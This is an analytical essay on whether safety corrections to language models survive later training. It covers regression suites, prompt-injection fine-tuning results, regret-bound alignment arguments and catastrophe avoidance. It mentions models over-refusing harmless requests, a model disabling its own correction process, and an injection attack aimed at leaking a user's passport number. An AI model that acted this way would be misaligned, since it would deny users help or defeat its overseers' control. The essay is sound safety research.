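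Computation is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (*Same accuracy, twice as fast*, 2025) estimate that training a large network once on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled images, costs about 50 times as much as the disks needed to store it.

### Experiments with image classifiers

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested an extreme form of restarting called GDumb, which keeps a small store of labelled images, balanced between the classes, and trains a new network from random weights on those images alone. In one test, images from ten classes arrived in groups and each method could store 500 of them. GDumb classified 45.8% of the test images correctly, and the best of the other methods reached 35.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 18.5%, about what a network would score if it could recognize only two of the ten classes. GDumb was also fast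 because its store was so small. It took 60 seconds in a timing comparison, while gradient episodic memory took 5,238.

GDumb had one advantage in this test, because it could train on its stored images many times, while its rivals could train only once on any new image outside their own stores. When the rivals could also make repeated passes, the outcome depended on how the classes arrived. With 100 classes arriving in 20 groups, GDumb averaged 45.2% and a method called BiC averaged 63.8%. When the networks started with 50 classes and learned the other 50 one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4% and BiC 47.1%. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods like BiC deteriorate over many steps. If so, restarting should be most useful to developers who correct a model in many small rounds.

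Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, kept all the old data and varied only the starting weights. They trained one network on half of a set of labelled photos and then on the whole set (a warm start), and another on the whole set from random weights. Both fitted the training photos equally well, but the warm-started network classified 51.7% of new photos correctly, against 56.2% for the other. With the Adam optimizer, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. So two networks can be equally consistent with the same stored data and still differ in how well they generalize.

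The gap widened when the photos arrived in batches of 1,000 and the network trained on everything so far after each batch. Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, a linear model with a convex loss, lost less than one percentage point. In the warm-started networks, new examples produced much larger gradients than old ones, which the networks already fitted. Ash and Adams think this imbalance may change how the networks learn.

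They found training settings that closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from random weights. The final weights also barely resembled the warm start, so training seemed to have erased what the network had learned before. Shrinking all the old weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before each round worked better. This closed the gap, and the network still fitted the data faster than one that started from random weights.

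Verwimp and colleagues built on this method. Their network learned 70 classes of images and then trained on all 100, with all the old data still available. Continuing from the old weights was slower and less accurate than starting afresh. Shrinking the weights to 40% of their size and adding noise made the continued training faster and more accurate. The researchers also penalized distance from the network's initial random weights, trained less often on the easiest and hardest old images, and shortened the learning-rate schedule. Together, these changes matched the accuracy of starting afresh with 2.7 times less computation. Using equal numbers of old and new images in each batch made no difference.

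*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the warm-start test and found that partial resets helped VGG-16, a large network, but gave smaller networks only marginal gains.

### Do language models have the same problem?

None of these experiments compared the three procedures on safety corrections to a language model, so the results may not carry over directly. The image networks started from random weights, but a language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, so a developer would restart from a pre-trained checkpoint. Ash and Adams note that their findings don't conflict with the well-known benefits of pre-training when new data are scarce.

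Continuing to train from the current weights may still make a language model worse at learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models with more than 100 million weights can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new text. Larger models could train on more text before this happened, but the amount grew more slowly than the number of weights. The paper tentatively concludes that scale delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. Safety corrections usually involve far less text than pre-training, so a few rounds of them might not be enough to cause it.

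The best-known account from a developer is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Meta used human feedback to train five successive versions of its chat model. For part of this training, the latest version generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version on the answers that a reward model scored highest. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the previous version. The model kept improving overall, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as rhyming in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

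Meta describes this loss of rhyming ability as forgetting, but according to the *Llama 2* report, each new version started from the base model. If so, later updates may not have overwritten the ability, and it is more likely that the third version's training data contained too few good rhymes. Restarting from a checkpoint removes the side effects of earlier rounds, but also anything useful they taught that the stored data don't teach again.

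Meta ran several rounds of red-teaming, involving more than 350 people in total, and used the results in further training. For the smallest model, the number of successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. On average, each new version rejected 90% of the prompts that had produced violations in earlier exercises. A consistent learner that had trained on all those prompts would have rejected 100%. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining failures Meta never corrected and how many it corrected before later training undid the correction.

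OpenAI's more recent loop for its Atlas browser agent prioritizes attacks that currently succeed, and OpenAI doesn't mention keeping earlier attacks in the training data once the agent resists them. If it drops them, a corrected failure could return unnoticed until the attacker found it again. OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, which later changes to the weights can't undo.

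### Regression suites

A *regression suite* is a set of old tests that developers rerun on every new version. It is useful because an average score can rise while individual answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In five updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But in each update, the new model failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 programming problems that the old model had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

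These reversals are called *negative flips*. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some updates. The rates were higher when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. These studies compared whole new releases on ordinary tasks, so they don't show how often safety corrections fail. They do show why developers need to compare versions input by input.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips without knowing the right answers. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while the change in an answer's probability between the two versions was often more useful on programming problems. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one case but gave no clear net gain in the two others they highlight. So a developer has to test a particular correction to know whether it has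 survived.

Testing an old attack once may not be enough to tell whether it still works. If it succeeds 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A regression suite detects when a failure returns but doesn't prevent it from returning. A developer can keep the recorded failures from reaching users by refusing to release any version that fails the suite. But rejecting a version doesn't fix it, and the developer may have no version that passes.

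*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an attempt to build the requirement into training. The method starts by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. To make this practical, it replaces the limit with a distillation term in the loss, which discourages flips but still allows them.

A model can also do well on old tests but still be easy to attack. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections paired with safe responses (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). On 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on the fine-tuned model.

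New attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often than the old ones. The strongest method tried to make the model reveal a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. Its success rate with the email tool, which the training data had covered, fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. With the calendar tool, which the training data had left out, it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had relied on the old attacks. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the calendar tool's rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, so a safeguard outside the weights can sometimes block attacks that still work after retraining.

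### Conflicts and gaps in the store

Cumulative retraining can't produce a consistent learner if the stored corrections contradict each other. For example, a threshold filter can't pass a score of 3 and block a score of 2. If the stored corrections include both, at least one failure will remain however long training lasts. Such conflicts can arise when a developer changes its policy or when people disagree about the right response. In Meta's safety tests, agreement between raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches, where 1 is perfect agreement.

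A growing store can cause problems even without contradictions. If it contains only harmful requests, a model can fit it perfectly by refusing everything, just as rule 1 of the message filter fits every message that the filter should have blocked. Partial replay of safety examples made some models refuse many more harmless requests. Similarly, when Meta increased the amount of safety data in training, its model's refusal rate on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous rose from 15% to 27%. One version refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet, because it treated the name as a reference to a drug.

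The average helpfulness score stayed the same as Meta added safety data, so it didn't reveal that the model was refusing harmless requests. Developers can reduce this problem by treating each such refusal as a counterexample too and storing the request with a helpful answer. A model that refuses everything would then no longer fit the stored examples. But this works only if testers look for refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers.

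Even a balanced store contains only recorded failures. When Meta published its report, its red-teaming had covered only English responses, although some prompts were in other languages. Retraining on every failure from those exercises would not directly protect against harmful responses in another language, such as French.

A store of failures also leaves out what the model did well from the start. If earlier versions could already rhyme, no tester would have reported rhyming as a failure, so retraining on every recorded failure would not have protected that ability. Meta solved this problem by storing good answers as well as correcting bad ones. Developers can do the same for any ability they think to check, but each addition makes every later round of retraining take more compute.

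## Do safety arguments that use mistake bounds depend on permanent elimination?

Most safety arguments that use mistake bounds don't depend on permanent elimination. They require a limit on total failures or a low average failure rate, and a learner can meet either condition even if it loses some corrections. Permanence matters most when a single failure would be disastrous.

The argument that repeated testing and training will make a model safe has three premises:

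1. Training can reach some setting of the weights that behaves safely on every input.
2. Every failure that testers find leads to an update.
3. Every update makes progress that later updates do not undo.

The conclusion that failures eventually run out also requires each update to make some minimum amount of progress, and the possible progress to be finite. The first two premises may be false, but forgetting mainly calls the third into question.

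### What has to last

The third premise can mean that each correction lasts, or only that training keeps getting closer to a safe model. Some safety arguments need even less than that:

| What has to last | What follows | Can the learner lose corrections? |
|---|---|---|
| Each correction | No corrected failure returns | No |
| Net progress towards a safe setting of the weights | The total number of failures is limited | Yes |
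| A falling average loss | Failures become rarer but may never stop | Yes |

Hypothesis elimination with a finite class meets the first two conditions. The perceptron, as shown earlier, meets the second without the first.

A regret bound of order √T guarantees only the third condition. Ignoring constant factors, it allows 100 failures in 10,000 trials and 1,000 failures in a million. The permitted failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the permitted total keeps growing.

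### An argument that uses elimination

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply a version-space method to language models and ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it responds to a restricted request. They study in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

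In their account, each possible response is a hypothesis about which tokens belong in the reply. The version space starts as a set of safe responses. At each step, the learner predicts whether a candidate token belongs to the safest response, using the rule that achieves Littlestone's optimal bound. It then eliminates every response that disagrees with the right answer. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses.

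Spelda and Stritecky cite a 2017 proof by Manurangsi and Rubinstein that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor. They conclude that neither developers nor attackers can predict the number of mistakes, so attackers can't predictably break the model's safety training. They think this favours responsible developers, who can still test and repair the model, as long as the safe responses stay secret.

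The hardness result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It applies even when the full list of responses is available, and anyone with that list can get a mistake bound by counting them. With a million safe responses, the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, although the optimal bound may be much lower. Attackers also don't need to know the dimension, because one prompt that works is enough. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible.

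Their experiments consist of a few prompts to commercial models. In the main example, the safe response is a 13-token sentence, and they take 13 as the mistake bound. But the Littlestone dimension is a property of a set of responses, and a set containing only that sentence has dimension zero.

The argument depends on permanent elimination, but only within one response. The next conversation starts with the full set of safe responses again, because the weights haven't changed. A bound of 19 mistakes per response doesn't limit the total over many conversations, so it can't show that a model will eventually stop failing.

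### Does a forward pass eliminate hypotheses?

Spelda and Stritecky assume that a model can do something like elimination in context, but they don't show that it does. A *forward pass*, one computation of a network's output from its input, has an advantage over incremental fine-tuning because the prompt still contains all the earlier examples. A model could check each new answer against them, as a consistent learner does with stored examples, but nothing guarantees that it will.

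The algorithm also needs to learn the right answer after every token. Nobody supplies this information while a deployed model is writing a reply.

One of Spelda and Stritecky's prompts gives some evidence against elimination. They asked GPT-4o what follows from the difficulty of computing the Littlestone dimension, and added a false hint that contradicted the safe response. The model's answer agreed with the hint. A learner that starts with only safe responses and eliminates some of them can't end up with an unsafe one. But this is a single prompt, and the model may never have represented the task as a choice among safe responses.

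A better test would put labelled messages from the filter example into a prompt and ask the model to classify more messages. If the model eliminates rules, it should correctly classify every message already labelled in the prompt, and the order of the messages should not affect its answers. A wrong answer about a labelled message would rule out strict elimination. Right answers would be weaker evidence, since the model could copy the labels.

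### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a regret bound instead. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. For this to hold, developers must be able to collect new data and retrain the model before its behaviour does irreversible harm. When the inputs change, the model may do badly until retraining adapts it, but these periods do little harm in total.

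Suppose a single decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, training lags *k* decisions behind deployment, and the model makes T decisions. The goal is for the model's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most the order of

ρk√T.

For example, let ρ be one dollar and *k* be 100. Ignoring constant factors, the allowed shortfall is $100,000 after a million decisions, or ten cents per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is a million dollars, or one cent per decision.

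To connect this goal to gradient descent, Christiano values each decision by the expected outcome if the model makes that decision and is aligned from then on. The total shortfall, called the model's regret, is then the sum over all decisions of the aligned decision's value minus the actual decision's value. If developers could measure these values, the loss were convex, and the aligned model were fixed, the usual regret bound for gradient descent would apply.

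The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so Christiano doesn't claim a proof. He argues that poor optimization hurts both aligned and unaligned models, so the relevant comparison is with the best model training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why the aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. In a 2018 online discussion, Christiano said all the evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent on neural networks having such a regret bound in practice.

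This argument doesn't need corrections to be permanent. A failure that returns causes a loss of at most ρ per decision until training corrects it, the same as a new failure. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, ordinary refitting made four mistakes, while a learner that kept every correction made two. If each mistake leads to a one-dollar refund, the two extra mistakes from forgetting cost two dollars.

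But the argument does need forgetting to become rarer. If old failures keep returning at a constant rate, regret grows in proportion to T and the bound fails. This happens in Schliserman and colleagues' four-weight network, which is wrong every time when its two tasks alternate. Keeping the weights it had after the first task would make it right half the time, so its regret grows without limit even compared with weights that training has already found.

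That network fits each task completely before it sees the next. Alternating small steps between the tasks could avoid that problem. The example therefore shows a risk of training to convergence on one correction at a time, but it doesn't refute Christiano's view.

A regret bound also doesn't determine when the failures happen. Another participant in the 2018 discussion pointed out that a model with 1,000 fewer failures than its bound allows could get the next 1,000 questions wrong. Christiano agreed and said that one would have to run the task 1,001 times to be sure of a good result. This is practical for a task that developers can repeat safely, but not for one where the first wrong answer does lasting damage.

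### A safety case based on an error rate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It outlines an argument a developer might one day make that the agent is safe. Training uses debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins.

The argument makes four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; playing well means being wrong in only a small fraction of cases; continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε; and the agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that rate. The setup supports the last claim, because the agent works in an offline data centre that the developer resets after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong version of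 this argument yet, partly because a model might avoid exploring strategies that training would reward.

This argument still holds if some individual corrections fail, as long as the overall error rate stays below ε throughout deployment. That is a stronger condition than a low long-run average.

For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and needs 50 bad ones to cause serious harm. At an error rate of 1%, it takes about ten bad actions per run. If an update brings back old failures that affect 8% of actions, the next run could contain 80 bad actions, even if the average over a year stays below 1%. Buhl and colleagues therefore require updates frequent enough to prevent large deviations. They also say that this step fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm.

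### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Christiano in the 2018 discussion. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) quotes both sides. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to produce functions with "weird squiggles", which are errors on special inputs that look like ordinary training data. He thinks no practical increase in computing power would remove them, and that a powerful AI system would probably encounter them because it would search hard for unusual plans and inputs.

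This objection is mainly about the first premise, not the third. If training can't reach a model without such errors, testers will keep finding new failures even if every correction is permanent. The lookup-table filter has a similar problem when there are too many possible inputs to correct one by one.

Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity and data to be right about all slightly altered images than about most of them. With enough of both, he thought, training on adversarial inputs would probably work. Developers would also train on the unusual inputs that the system actually produces. Some errors would remain, but they would be tolerable in a low-stakes setting.

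Later experiments with image classifiers give Christiano's reply some support. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Gaziv and others, who trained classifiers to resist small changes to images and then attacked them with larger ones. The changes that fooled the classifiers also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size did not. The attacks therefore relied on features that matter to people, not just on quirks of the network.

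These results concern images and changes of limited size, whereas a jailbreak can rewrite a whole prompt. This kind of adversarial training also repeatedly generates attacks on the current network from its training images, which is closer to replay than to fine-tuning once on each new failure. The experiments therefore don't show whether separate corrections made one after another would last.

In another experiment in the same post, Gilmer and others trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. It made no errors on ten million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place in most directions, so an adversary could still find points that it misclassified. Such errors would hardly matter if we cared only about the average error rate, but they would matter if one were enough to cause a disaster.

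### When one failure is too many

Christiano considers severe failures the harder problem. Retraining can't help if the model's first response to an unfamiliar input is to disable the process that would have corrected it.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows why ordinary regret bounds are inadequate when harm can be irreparable. Such bounds allow any number of mistakes, of any severity, as long as the average regret goes to zero. For irreparable harm, the relevant quantity is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances for the individual rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a 1% risk per round makes catastrophe almost certain. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per round has to be about one in a million.

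A mistake bound doesn't solve this problem even if elimination is permanent. The halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes in the eight-rule filter, but the first one could be catastrophic. The learner needs a way to find out the right answer without making the mistake.

Like the cautious Bayesian learners described earlier, the learner in Plaut and colleagues' work can ask a mentor for help. They assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is probably also safe for similar inputs. In general, a learner that rarely asks is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, their algorithm avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor and eventually needs help only rarely. So a finite mistake bound is still useful when mistakes are irreparable, provided the learner can ask for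 help.

*Total* regret in this setting has to go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that this differs from regret going to zero as time passes, and that developers must choose the algorithm's settings to suit the planned number of rounds.

For a learner that can request answers, forgetting one is harmless if the learner detects the gap, because it can request the answer again, but dangerous if it acts confidently on a wrong answer. An ordinary gradient update doesn't record which earlier corrections it has weakened, so a fine-tuned model may have no signal that it should make a request.

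Permanence is most valuable for severe failures that testers find in a simulation. The first occurrence does no harm, but a recurrence after release could be disastrous. Developers can freeze the weights so that later training doesn't undo the correction. Christiano suggested freezing a model that seems acceptable and then testing it for much longer. But the low-stakes argument relies on continued training to handle new inputs, so a developer who wants to keep training and still guard against severe failures has to repeat the tests for them before releasing each update.

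Christiano also hopes that models can leave a wide margin around actions that might cause irreversible harm. Many different models could do this, and developers would continue training within that set. Later updates could then undo ordinary corrections, as long as no update took the model outside the set. This is a much weaker requirement than keeping every correction, but the model must still stay in the set permanently, and nothing in an ordinary gradient update ensures that.
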